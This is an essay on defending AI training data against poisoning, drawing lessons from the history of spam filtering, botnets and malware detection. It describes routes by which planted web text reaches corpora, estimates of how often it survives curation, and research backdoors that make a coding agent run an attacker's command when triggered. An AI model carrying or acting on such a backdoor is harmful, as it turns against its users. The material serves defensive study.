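# What the history of spam and malware predicts for defending AI training data against poisoning

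## What is training-data poisoning, and what would count as winning against it?

Training-data poisoning means placing material in an AI model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that developers collect from the open web, where almost anyone can publish. Researchers have altered test models this way, and opponents of AI have begun trying it on commercial ones. Developers filter what they collect, but they built most of their filters to remove junk rather than to stop deliberate attacks. The operators of email services, search engines and antivirus products have tried for decades to stay ahead of people who study their defences and adapt, and their experience is the best available guide to how the contest over training data may go.

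### From web page to training corpus

A training corpus is the collection of text or other data from which a model learns. It usually begins with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Many developers start from the public archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation whose November 2026 crawl alone holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes (about 420 terabytes). Saved pages contain computer code, menus and advertising as well as prose, so extraction software pulls out the main text. Developers then filter the pages. Simple rules drop those that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language detector might keep only English pages, for example. A blocklist removes sites with a record of spam or pornography, and a classifier, itself a small trained model, scores each page for quality. Developers also delete duplicate text,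 a step called deduplication.

Curation consists of extraction, deduplication and filtering. Developers order these steps differently, but the steps have changed little in recent years. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes using a version of them to turn 96 crawls into a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same steps for a model trained on 20.7 trillion. Most of what curation removes is repeated text. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus made from twelve years of crawls, deleting exact copies cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blocklist of spam and adult sites then removed only another 2.3 billion.

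In pretraining, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts each next token in the finished corpus well. Fine-tuning then uses much smaller, more carefully chosen sets of sample answers to imitate, pairs of answers with the better one marked, and tasks with a reward for success. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) publishes every stage for a family of open models, from pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, through training on 100 billion tokens of specialised material such as mathematics and code, to the last round of fine-tuning.

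An outsider can add text to this process in several places. The most obvious is their own website, but they can also add text to other people's pages through comment sections, forums and wikis. Some publishers distribute datasets as lists of web addresses instead of the text itself. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes it is privately curated and usually safe. That seems slightly too optimistic, because some developers gather fine-tuning data from large numbers of human participants, as the NIST guide notes. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) also warns of poisoned datasets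 and poisoned copies of ready-made models that can make a coding agent act against its user.

The inclusion probability is the chance that an attempt to plant text on a web page gets that text into the final corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated it for reader comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They scanned about 182,000 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with their own text on saved copies, to avoid disturbing live sites, and ran standard curation software. Extraction preserved the planted comment 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages passed the rule-based, language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13%, or roughly one attempt in 750.

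The 0.13% chance is for a page drawn at random from the crawl. An attacker can check whether a page has comments before choosing it, and for pages that do, the same figures imply a chance near 4%. However, the simulation began with comments already in place, so it left out moderators, login requirements and the possibility that the next crawl misses the page, all of which would lower the chance. Graf and colleagues also examined automated web advertisements and concluded that their text does not reach the corpus, because it never appears in the text that crawlers save.

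Planted material has already reached real datasets. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI run on websites to feed crawlers endless junk or plausible errors. They found 564 distinct documents from these tools in the Common Crawl archives and a single page in FineWeb, which is negligible in a corpus of that size. Their tests of curation are less reassuring. Deliberately faulty code got through a public pipeline almost as often as ordinary code, because the filters check a document's form and not whether its content is correct.

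### Poisoning, evasion and live lookup

People often use "poisoning" for attacks that work differently, such as evasion, which means disguising an item so that an already trained filter lets it through. A spammer who misspells a drug's name to get past a mail filter is evading it, and the filter stays the same. Poisoning changes the filter, for example when a spammer gets misleading messages into the mail it learns from. An attacker who wants to poison a language model usually has to do some of both, because the planted text must pass the curation filters before a model can learn from it.

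Many chatbots also search the web while they answer. Live-lookup manipulation means changing the pages they find, which affects the answer but not the training. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks by whether the attacker controls the training data or the documents that a finished model takes in at run time. Journalists tend not to make this distinction. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) recounts how misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages that the search engine finds for each query, so this was probably live-lookup manipulation.

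The distinction matters most for repair. Once a page is corrected, the next lookup can return the corrected text. A model that learned a falsehood in pretraining keeps it until developers train it out or retrain the model from scratch, which is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of their larger model at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at rental prices, and the leading commercial models cost far more.

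Researchers had terms for these attacks well before chatbots. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) classified attacks on learning systems by influence, damage and specificity. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe or fool the finished system without affecting its training. Damage can be to integrity, when the system accepts harmful items; to availability, when it makes so many errors that it becomes useless; or to privacy, when it reveals confidential information. Specificity ranges from a single target to any target. Under this scheme, all data poisoning is causative, and everyday spam is an exploratory integrity attack.

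Huang and colleagues also modelled the contest as a game in which the defender moves first, by choosing a learning method. The attacker, who may know that choice, then decides how to corrupt the training data, the later inputs or both. After that, the system learns and meets new cases. Since the attacker moves second, a defence that works before attackers know about it has not yet been tested against attackers who can adapt to it.

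Some poisoners want to make a model worse at its work in general, which is called an availability attack. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to a near-endless supply of faulty code, which they can hide in their pages for crawlers to collect. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes its organisers as wanting to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A weakness of such attacks is that the damage usually shows up in routine measurements of performance, at least in classifiers, as Vassilev and colleagues observe.

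A less noticeable aim is to shift a model's opinions or recommendations. The attacker might want the model to favour one manufacturer over another or to repeat a political claim. Graf and colleagues describe this as using the future model as a proxy for reaching its users. The model's overall performance need not suffer, so routine measurements may not detect the change.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. Hu and colleagues built backdoors into small test models, which ran an attacker's command on the user's computer when the trigger appeared and otherwise performed as well as clean models. Like a shift of opinion, a backdoor is an integrity attack. The aims of poisoning differ in how much text they need and in what success is worth, so a claim that poisoning "works" means little unless it specifies the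 aim.

### Three older contests

Email spam is unsolicited bulk mail, sent mainly to advertise or defraud. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) traces it to 1978, when Digital Equipment Corporation announced a new computer system to more than 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1994 the law firm Canter & Siegel advertised its immigration services to over six thousand online discussion groups and helped popularize the word "spam". By the time Ferrara wrote, spammers were sending billions of messages a day. Anyone can write to an email address, and each message costs next to nothing. Mail providers respond with filters that learn from examples of wanted and unwanted mail.

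Web spam targets search engines. From the late 1990s, spammers tried to raise a chosen site's ranking by stuffing pages with misleading content and building link farms, which are groups of sites that link to one another to look important. Of the three precedents, this one looks most like poisoning, because the spammer writes for a crawler and depends on what the crawler's owner decides to keep. Ferrara defines digital spam broadly, as unwanted content meant for "steering the behavior of humans or the system itself", and data poisoning would fit that definition.

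Malware is harmful software, such as viruses, worms that spread between machines unaided, and programs that lock a victim's files for ransom. Antivirus software traditionally recognised it by signatures, fixed patterns that identify a known malicious file. The author of a blocked program can alter it and try again. Antivirus companies then collect new samples and use them to derive new signatures or retrain their detectors, so they too learn from material their opponents wrote. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks targeted a generator of worm signatures in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008.

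The histories of spam and malware are plausible precedents for training-data poisoning because all three involve an open channel, attempts that take little money or effort, and defenders who learn from data that attackers can partly write. Huang and colleagues identified the periodic retraining of spam and virus detectors as an opening for attackers, and developers of language models similarly return to the web for new text.

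### When an attack pays

The share of attacks that a defence blocks does not settle who is winning. A filter that stops 99% of spam may leave spamming profitable, and one that stops half may end it if margins are thin. What counts is the attacker's balance. Let *s* be the share of attempts that survive every defence, *V* the value of one success and *c* the cost of one attempt. An attack pays when

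*s* × *V* > *c*

In an example with invented numbers, an attacker posts a million comments at a tenth of a cent each. One in a thousand stays up, and each of those is worth $2 to the attacker. The defender then adds a new filter, and the attacker finds wording that partly defeats it. Finally, the defender makes each attempt more expensive, perhaps by requiring a verified account.

| Situation (invented figures) | Survivors | Return | Cost | Attacker's result |
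|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new filter | 1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | gains $1,000 |
| New filter | 200 | $400 | $1,000 | loses $600 |
| Attacker adapts | 700 | $1,400 | $1,000 | gains $400 |
| Cost per attempt doubles | 700 | $1,400 | $2,000 | loses $600 |

The filter worked only until the attacker found new wording. The effect of the higher cost lasts longer, because even if the attacker evaded the filter and got back to 1,000 survivors, the campaign would only break even. Attackers can still look for ways to lower *c* again.

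Defenders have a stable advantage when attacks cost more than they return even after attackers adapt, and when defenders can sustain the defence. The inequality must therefore fail with the values of *s* and *c* that hold after adaptation. Defenders must also be able to keep paying for staff and computing, and to tolerate the false positives, which are legitimate items that a defence wrongly blocks or removes. A mail provider could end spam by refusing all mail, and a developer could end web poisoning by not using web data, but neither would count as winning because the legitimate material would be lost too.

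In poisoning, *V* may not be revenue. For the organisers of Poison Fountain, it is whatever they would willingly spend to harm a model, so a defence that only cuts revenue will not discourage them. A single surviving document may also be worth nothing if the effect requires a certain number of them, in which case the attacker has to compare the value of the whole result with the cost of the whole campaign. Graf and colleagues calculate the number of attempts needed as *n*/*p*, where *n* is the number of documents required and *p* is the probability of inclusion. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, so with *p* at 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages.

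We can compare contests as different as these using three measures. Adaptation time is how long one side takes to respond effectively to a change by the other. If the attacker in the example found new wording in a week and the filter had taken three months to build, the attacker had the advantage on this measure. Cost to each side covers the attacker's *c* and the defender's costs, including those of false positives. Durability is the share of a defence's effect that remains after attackers learn of it and adapt, and a durable defence keeps most of its effect. The hypothetical filter cut survivors by 800 per million attempts at first but by only 300 after attackers adapted, so it kept 37.5% of its effect and was not durable.

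## How did email filters hold back spam, and how quickly did spammers adapt?

Email providers have kept inboxes usable for more than twenty years, even though spammers never stopped sending. Their filters check both the computer that sent a message and the message's content. Spammers found ways round both checks, sometimes within hours, but many spent years using methods that filters could already detect. How quickly they adapted depended largely on what the change would cost them.

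### Blocking the sending computer

In the 1990s many mail servers were open relays, which forwarded mail for anyone. A spammer could give a relay one message and a long list of recipients, and the relay's owner paid for the delivery. Volunteers and companies responded with blocklists of IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet) that had sent spam. A receiving server can look up the sending computer's address before it accepts any of the message's text, so refusing mail from a listed address takes almost no resources.

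Blocklists gave relay owners a reason to close their relays, but new ones kept appearing. In 2002 many open relays and open proxies, which pass on anyone's traffic, came online in Asia, mainly Korea and China, and spam surged around the world. Some internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain Asian countries, as Fawcett recounts in *"In vivo" Spam Filtering* (2003). That stopped the spam but also blocked every legitimate message from those countries.

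Spammers also turned to botnets, which send each campaign from thousands of hijacked home and office computers, many with no record of sending spam. By 2010 botnets were sending about 88% of spam, according to a figure from the security company Symantec cited by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues in *The Underground Economy of Spam* (2011). Virus Bulletin's *An update on spamming botnets* (2009) examined two million spam messages from 2006 to 2009 and found the hijacked computers spreading widely across the internet's addresses. Earlier research had suggested that a few address ranges sent most spam, but with spam coming from more ranges, blocking by range would miss more of it or block more innocent users.

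Blocklist operators had to list individual addresses and keep their lists up to date. Stone-Gross and colleagues could measure how quickly they did this because they had obtained 16 servers belonging to the Cutwail botnet, including its operators' records. Each bot regularly checked whether it was on a blocklist and reported the result. Blocklists included 12.8% of bots an hour after they came online, 46.4% after three hours, 75.3% after six and 90% after about 18.

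Even a few hours gave a bot time to send a lot of spam. In the fastest operation on those servers, each active bot sent about 342,000 messages a day, or some 43,000 in three hours at a steady rate. After three hours, more than half of new bots were still not on a blocklist. The lasting effect of blocklists was to raise spammers' costs. Botnet operators had to keep replacing their machines, and sellers charged more for "clean" bots that were not yet on any blocklist.

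Receiving servers accepted only about 30% of Cutwail's 1.7 trillion recorded delivery attempts. Blocklists caused only 16.9% of the failures, while invalid email addresses caused 53.3%. Blocklists stopped much more mail at large providers. In 2011, Yahoo refused about 80% of incoming mail because of the sender's IP address. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Yahoo's covers mail from every source, including machines that had long been on blocklists.

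### Filters that learn from words

The first content filters used handwritten rules, such as one that looked for "click here". Learning filters instead work out from examples which words suggest spam. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, proposed one of the first, and the programmer Paul Graham made the idea popular in 2002. The filter counts how often each word occurs in a user's spam and in their legitimate mail. In an example from Graham, "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and in 3 of 500 legitimate ones. Its spam probability is then

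(200/1000) / (200/1000 + 3/500) = 0.2 / 0.206 ≈ 0.971

"Cash" is 33 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, so if the two kinds of mail are equally common, the odds that a message containing it is spam are 33 to 1, or about 97%. The filter then combines the evidence from several words. Suppose that "meeting" is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam (an invented figure). If the filter treats the words as independent, a message containing both has odds of 3.3 to 1, or a 77% chance of being spam. Another word ten times as common in legitimate mail would cut the chance to 25%.

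Bayesian filtering worked much better than early research had suggested. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) notes that the more effective of two filters presented in 1998 caught 92% of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail. Graham's own filter, which he had tuned himself, missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* (Cormack and Lynam) reports a stricter test of six open-source filters on 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004. The filters processed the messages in order of arrival and received corrections along the way. The study found that such filters could remove 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate mail.

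The 0.1% matters as much as the 98% because a spam message that gets through is a slight annoyance, but a lost job offer may be serious. Fawcett also reports that a filtering company's technical chief thought even a few false positives defeat the purpose of filtering, because users start searching their spam folders for missing mail.

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), Graham argued that the message was the spammers' weak point, since "they have to deliver their message". Spammers responded by making the text harder for software to read. Fawcett collected examples such as "v.ia.g.ra" and words split by formatting code that disappears when the message is displayed. Other spammers padded their messages with ordinary words, which exploits the arithmetic above. Filter developers began removing the hidden code and stray punctuation before reading the text, and counting the disguise itself as evidence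 of spam.

Some spammers hid their text in pictures. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) studied 5.5 million messages sent to an archive's decoy addresses between 1998 and 2013, and found image attachments in under 5% throughout that period, so this was never the usual method, at least in the mail that reached those addresses.

A learning filter also becomes less accurate as its training examples age. *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* (Martins da Cruz and Cormack, 2009) trained a filter on progressively older mail and tested it on one recent month. It measured the chance that the filter would rank a random legitimate message as more suspicious than a random spam message. This chance was 0.02% with training mail from the month before and 0.2% with mail about six months old, which is ten times higher but still only one pair in 500.

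Combining old legitimate mail with new spam harmed the filter more than using old mail for both, because the filter learned to tell the messages apart partly by their dates. Any detector trained on examples collected at different times could have the same problem.

The most professional spammers tested their messages against a filter before sending them. Each Cutwail control server ran a copy of SpamAssassin, a free and widely used filter, and customers could adjust a message until it passed. Spammers could therefore adapt to a public filter in minutes. A poisoner can test data the same way against published curation software, although a developer's private filters may still catch what passes.

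### CAPTCHAs and paid labour

Spammers also wanted accounts at free webmail services, because a receiver can hardly blocklist a whole service that millions of honest people use. Many websites responded with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that people can solve more easily than software can. Users usually had to type out distorted letters shown in a picture.

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues point out in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) that CAPTCHAs reversed the usual roles. A spam filter has to recognise whatever spammers invent, whereas a website invents the CAPTCHA and the attacker has to recognise it, which is harder. They give the example of a program that could solve puzzles from reCaptcha, a popular supplier, about 18% of the time. The program was reported in December 2009, and by late January reCaptcha had changed its puzzles. They calculated that a solver costing $10,000 to write would need 20 million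 correct answers before it became cheaper than human labour, and few would keep working that long.

However, spammers could hire people to solve CAPTCHAs, and this labour soon became very cheap. Advertisements offered workers as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007, about $1.50 in mid-2008 and $1 in mid-2009. Employers had moved their recruiting from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Motoyama and colleagues tested eight solving services over about five months. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand puzzles, the median answer took 14 seconds, and 86% to 89% of answers were correct at all but one service.

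CAPTCHAs thus raised *c*, the cost of an attempt, from almost nothing to a tenth of a cent or slightly more, which deterred only spammers who expected to earn less than that from an account. CAPTCHAs had stopped the software of the time, but the defence relied on attackers not paying people to solve them.

### How fast did spammers change their methods?

Three studies used the SpamAssassin filter to measure how spammers adapted over several years. It applies hundreds of tests, each checking for one sign of spam, such as a subject line in capitals. Each match adds points, and a message that reaches a threshold, usually 5, counts as spam. By running the tests on archived spam, researchers can see when each technique came into use and whether it disappeared.

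In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb became the first to sort spammers' techniques by what became of them, using an archive with about 39,000 spam messages for each month. Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* (2008) did the same with 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007, many of them sent to South African school users.

| What happened to the technique | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
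| Died out | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Persisted | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Mixed or erratic | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

Both studies found that about half of the techniques died out, but differences in method make that agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, and their "extinct" group includes techniques that rarely appeared in their mail. They also used a different version of SpamAssassin and far fewer messages, and they warn that these differences severely limit the comparison. Neither study's counts show whether filters caused the decline.

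In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected from 1998 to 2010. They switched off the blocklist tests and used only rules about the messages themselves. Almost every version did best on spam from the year before its release and was less effective on later spam. For example, the January 2007 version was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

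That looks like adaptation within a year, but part of the effect would appear even if spammers ignored filters, because developers write rules for the spam they have recently seen and spammers drop techniques over time anyway. In one of the study's examples, spammers used less and less HTML trickery (hiding words with web formatting code) from the end of 2003. Guerra and colleagues attribute this to detection, but SpamAssassin's rules against it first appeared in its 2004 version. Other filters may have caught it earlier.

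Some spam techniques became rare after SpamAssassin began to detect them. The share of spam with a faulty imitation of the identifying code that Microsoft Outlook gives each message fell from 23% to 1%, and the share with subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. Other techniques became more common after detection. Five of the ten with the largest increases involve the greeting in which a sending computer gives its name to the receiving server. Bots often gave names that looked like home internet connections or were not proper server names.

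A spammer can retype a subject line in seconds, but has to change the sending software to alter the greeting it sends to the receiving mail server. Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*, which defends the project's decision to publish its rules, argues that some rules detect hard-to-change side effects of spamming programs, and that most spammers do not write their own programs. Such rules can keep working even though everyone can read them.

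Some researchers concluded that spam as a whole changed slowly. In 2004 Terry Sullivan applied SpamAssassin's tests to 2,500 spam messages and used a statistical method to reduce the results to two dimensions. According to Guerra and colleagues, the dimension that stayed the same over time held 70% of the information and the one that changed held 16%. Juntunen, who had supplied the messages from a personal collection begun in late 2000, reported the conclusion that spam changes "a lot more slowly than common thought suggests". However, the method would have missed any new trick that none of SpamAssassin's tests covered.

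The history of one SpamAssassin rule supports Sullivan. The filter's developers added it in May 2004 to recognise an odd way of marking the boundaries between parts of a message. It matched 17.5% of their spam collection and no legitimate mail. Justin Mason, one of the developers, reported in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) that the rule became only slightly less effective after its general release that September and still caught a good portion of spam the following May. He suspected that many spammers used pirated software they could not update, and that they cared more about getting past AOL's filters than SpamAssassin, because AOL was then a very large provider.

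These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of spam and different spammers. Topics changed within weeks, while the software used to send spam changed over years. Fawcett describes, for example, a flood of advertisements for playing cards showing wanted Iraqi officials that came in April 2003 and soon subsided. Guerra and colleagues also found several generations of spam in circulation at any time. Nearly half of the spam at the end of their study belonged to a group that SpamAssassin had detected reliably since 2007, while another group, which started to grow in 2007, evaded every version until 2009.

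When spammers adapt slowly, it helps mail providers, because their users mostly notice the total amount of spam. It is less reassuring for AI developers, because a single capable poisoner who adapts quickly might be enough to do harm.

### The brief effect of botnet takedowns

Shutting down a botnet looks like a better solution than filtering its output. In *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab*, John, Moshchuk and colleagues (2009) found that most of the spam they received came from a handful of botnets, so there were few targets to attack. In November 2008 internet providers cut off McColo, a hosting company whose customers included botnet operators. Martins da Cruz and Cormack's count of one person's mail shows daily spam dropping abruptly at that point.

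Cutwail, one of the botnets that lost servers, recovered within six months and was sending an estimated 46.5% of the world's spam by May 2009. It also survived the closure of another host in 2009, and an attempt by the security company FireEye to shut it down in 2010 reduced spam for only several weeks. In August 2010 Stone-Gross and colleagues identified 30 of its control servers and persuaded hosting companies to shut down more than 20. They call the short-term effect on Cutwail's spam significant, but they also cite a Symantec article on the takedown whose headline reported no effect on spam levels.

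The effects of takedowns were short-lived because operators could replace the equipment they lost. They still had their software and customers, and they could buy access to newly infected computers from other criminals. Some takedowns may still have been worthwhile, since each one interrupted business and yielded evidence. Measures to cut off spammers' income, such as blocking card payments, targeted something harder to replace.

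### Sender authentication and the large providers

Blocklists work on IP addresses, which spammers can change, and the original email system let anyone write any sender's name on a message. Three later standards deal with this weakness:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature, which the receiver checks against a key that the domain owner has published.
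- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these checks to the sender's address that the reader sees. It also lets the owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

A spammer can register a new domain and pass all three authentication checks. Authentication shows which domain is responsible for a message, but not whether its owner is honest. It is useful mainly because it lets a provider attach a reputation to a domain that a stranger cannot easily forge. A spammer who wants a good reputation must then build one or steal an account that already has one.

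For years many senders did not adopt these standards. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring all three from bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must also offer one-click unsubscribing for marketing mail and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar authentication requirements for its consumer mail services in May 2025. Google said that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users fell by about two-thirds. That drop reflects compliance, which is easier to achieve than a drop in spam because spammers can authenticate their mail too.

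Only very large providers could have imposed such rules, and filtering helped give them that power. A provider with hundreds of millions of mailboxes sees a new campaign early and can stop it before it reaches most users. Its users also supply a steady stream of new examples by marking messages as spam or not spam, although spammers have tried to rig those votes. Martins da Cruz and Cormack note that collecting and labelling recent mail may be impractical for others. Cutwail's operators tested their messages on their own copy of SpamAssassin, but a large provider can keep its filter private so that spammers have no copy to install.

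On Spamdot.biz, a private forum for spammers, email addresses at free services such as Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo sold for about half the price of other addresses. Stone-Gross and colleagues think this was probably because those services had better filters.

A small organisation that runs its own mail server has little data for its filter, and large providers may distrust its outgoing mail because they have seen so little of it. Many organisations have instead moved their email to Google or Microsoft. Spam filtering therefore works partly because email has become concentrated among a few providers, which its designers did not plan. A small developer of AI models may similarly lack data about attacks.

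### Spam now that AI can write it

Spam's share of email has fallen well below its peak. Symantec put it at more than 89% in 2010, and the security company Kaspersky put it at slightly under half in 2024 and 2025. Growth in legitimate mail can also lower the share, so the decline does not by itself show that spammers are sending less. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At that volume, even a 0.1% miss rate would let through about 15 million a day.

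Language models can now write many different, fluent messages, a task that used to slow spammers down. Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam in their sample in April 2025, compared with almost none before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their estimate was only 14% for emails that impersonate a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. These estimates are approximate because they rely on software to detect AI-written text. The researchers found that spammers mostly used AI to improve their wording, with little sign of new tactics. Better wording can make filters that analyze a message's text less effective, but it does not improve the reputation of the sender's IP address or domain.

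## What did spam earn and cost, and what reduced its profits?

Filters left spammers with very few customers per million messages, but sending was so cheap that those few might still make spam profitable. In 2008 an IBM representative put the income of a single botnet, Storm, at close to $2 million a day, while other analysts thought spammers made little money. Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, in *Show Me the Money* (2011), blame such disagreements on a lack of data. Several of these researchers had infiltrated Storm in the spring of 2008 to collect data.

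### One sale per 12 million emails

Storm's operators sent instructions through intermediary computers, called proxies, to the hijacked machines that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight proxies of their own and rewrote the web links in the instructions that passed through them. Some of Storm's spam then linked to imitation shops that took no payment details, and the researchers counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale. The experiment added no spam, because Storm would have sent the same messages through other proxies.

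One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Over 26 days, its results were as follows:

| Stage | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The researchers could not count how many emails reached an inbox, but they had Storm send some to test accounts. About 7 in 100,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, fewer than 2 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. Since the shop received 3 visits per 100,000 emails, and few people who see spam click on it, most visitors probably had weaker filters than these.

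The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or nearly $100 each. A spammer who advertises someone else's shop works on commission, and half of each sale would be about $49. Services that sent spam for hire charged roughly $80 per million emails. The return (*s* × *V*) was therefore far below the cost (*c*):

*s* × *V* = (28 / 347,590,389) × $49 ≈ $3.90 per million emails

*c* ≈ $80 per million emails

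A spammer who hired a service for the whole campaign would have paid about $27,800 to earn less than $1,400. To break even, they would have needed a price 20 times lower or a sale for every 600,000 emails instead of every 12.4 million. Chance could have made the number of sales 20 or 40 instead of 28, but even 40 sales would have earned far less than the service cost. Other goods and other campaigns may have sold better, and the researchers warned against applying their sales rate elsewhere.

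Storm went on sending pharmacy spam anyway. The most likely explanation is that its operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves, so they paid no one for delivery. Only the operators had reason to send the emails Storm used to infect new computers, and the pharmacy emails went to almost the same mix of email providers. The operators' main cost would then have been labour, which the researchers guessed at two or three good programmers. The eight proxies handled only about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole botnet's pharmacy sales may have been worth $3.5 million a year, half of which might have gone to the pharmacy.

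Filtering had therefore made this kind of spam unprofitable for people who rented a botnet at the usual price, but probably not for people who owned one. Cutwail's operators still had paying customers two years later, so renting must have been worthwhile for some goods or at some prices. A defence that reduces attackers' profits tends to remove the less capable ones first.

Storm also sent emails inviting people to open an electronic postcard, which was really a program that would infect their computer (the researchers substituted a harmless one). About one in 230,000 of these emails led someone to run the program, over 50 times the rate for pharmacy purchases. Strangers are much easier to persuade to open a file than to pay, so attackers who don't need the victim's money can succeed far more often.

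### What the shops took in

By 2010 most of the spam trade ran on affiliate programmes. A programme supplied the shop's web pages, took the payments and arranged delivery, while independent advertisers, including spammers, brought in customers in return for 30% to 50% of each sale. Kanich and colleagues estimated the programmes' sales by making test purchases. Many shops numbered their orders in sequence, so the difference between the numbers on two purchases showed roughly how many orders had been placed between them.

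After making 156 test purchases, researchers estimated that seven pharmacy programmes received more than 82,000 orders a month and three sellers of counterfeit software received more than 37,000. At typical prices, those orders would bring in about $9.8 million a month, or nearly $120 million a year. Shops issued order numbers before checking the customer's card, which makes the estimate somewhat too high, but the prices assume that everyone bought one item in the smallest quantity, which makes it somewhat too low.

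Leaked accounts from one programme, Rx-Promotion, supported the researchers' method. The accounts recorded $609,000 in sales over 27 days in 2010. Dividing that by the researchers' estimated number of orders gives $58 per order, close to their own price estimate of $57. After refunds, card fees and commissions, Rx-Promotion had about $270,000 left for drugs, staff and any profit. These programmes were real businesses, but their margins were thin enough that a modest rise in costs would hurt them.

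### A hundred dollars of harm for each dollar of sales

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million in revenue worldwide. The ratio of costs to revenue was therefore about 100 to 1, compared with an estimated 10 to 1 for car theft.

The economist Joshua Gans, who had discussed the paper at a conference, examined the total in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem* (2012). About $14 billion of it is users' time, and the other $6.5 billion is what businesses spend on anti-spam technology. Rao and Reiley assumed that people spend five seconds on each spam message that gets past their filter and that their time is worth $25 an hour, or about 3.5 cents per message. At that rate, $14 billion implies about 1.1 billion such messages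 a day.

Both parts of the cost estimate are rough. Gans asked around and thought one second per message more realistic, which cuts the cost of users' time to $2.8 billion. The technology figure is a guess, about equal to the annual revenue of the security company Symantec, and it doesn't subtract the part of this spending that is profit for security firms. It is also unclear whose costs the total covers. The paper's abstract assigns them to Americans, but a passage from the article that Hern (2012) quotes in *The economics of spam* calls $20 billion the worldwide total. Hern and Gans both give spammers' revenue as about $300 million. With that figure and one second per message, the ratio of cost to revenue falls, but only to about 31 to 1.

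Even a correct ratio would not show who was winning, because most of the cost fell on users rather than on those running the filters. On Rao and Reiley's figures, defenders spent about 30 times as much as the spam trade took in, but the spending was worthwhile because email is worth far more. They estimated that without filters, users would receive 100 times as much spam and the loss would exceed $1 trillion, though they did not mean this literally, since people would stop using email first. Gans regards the $8 billion to $20 billion a year as the price of letting strangers write to us, and asks Digitopoly's readers to consider whether it is worth paying.

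### The search for a bottleneck

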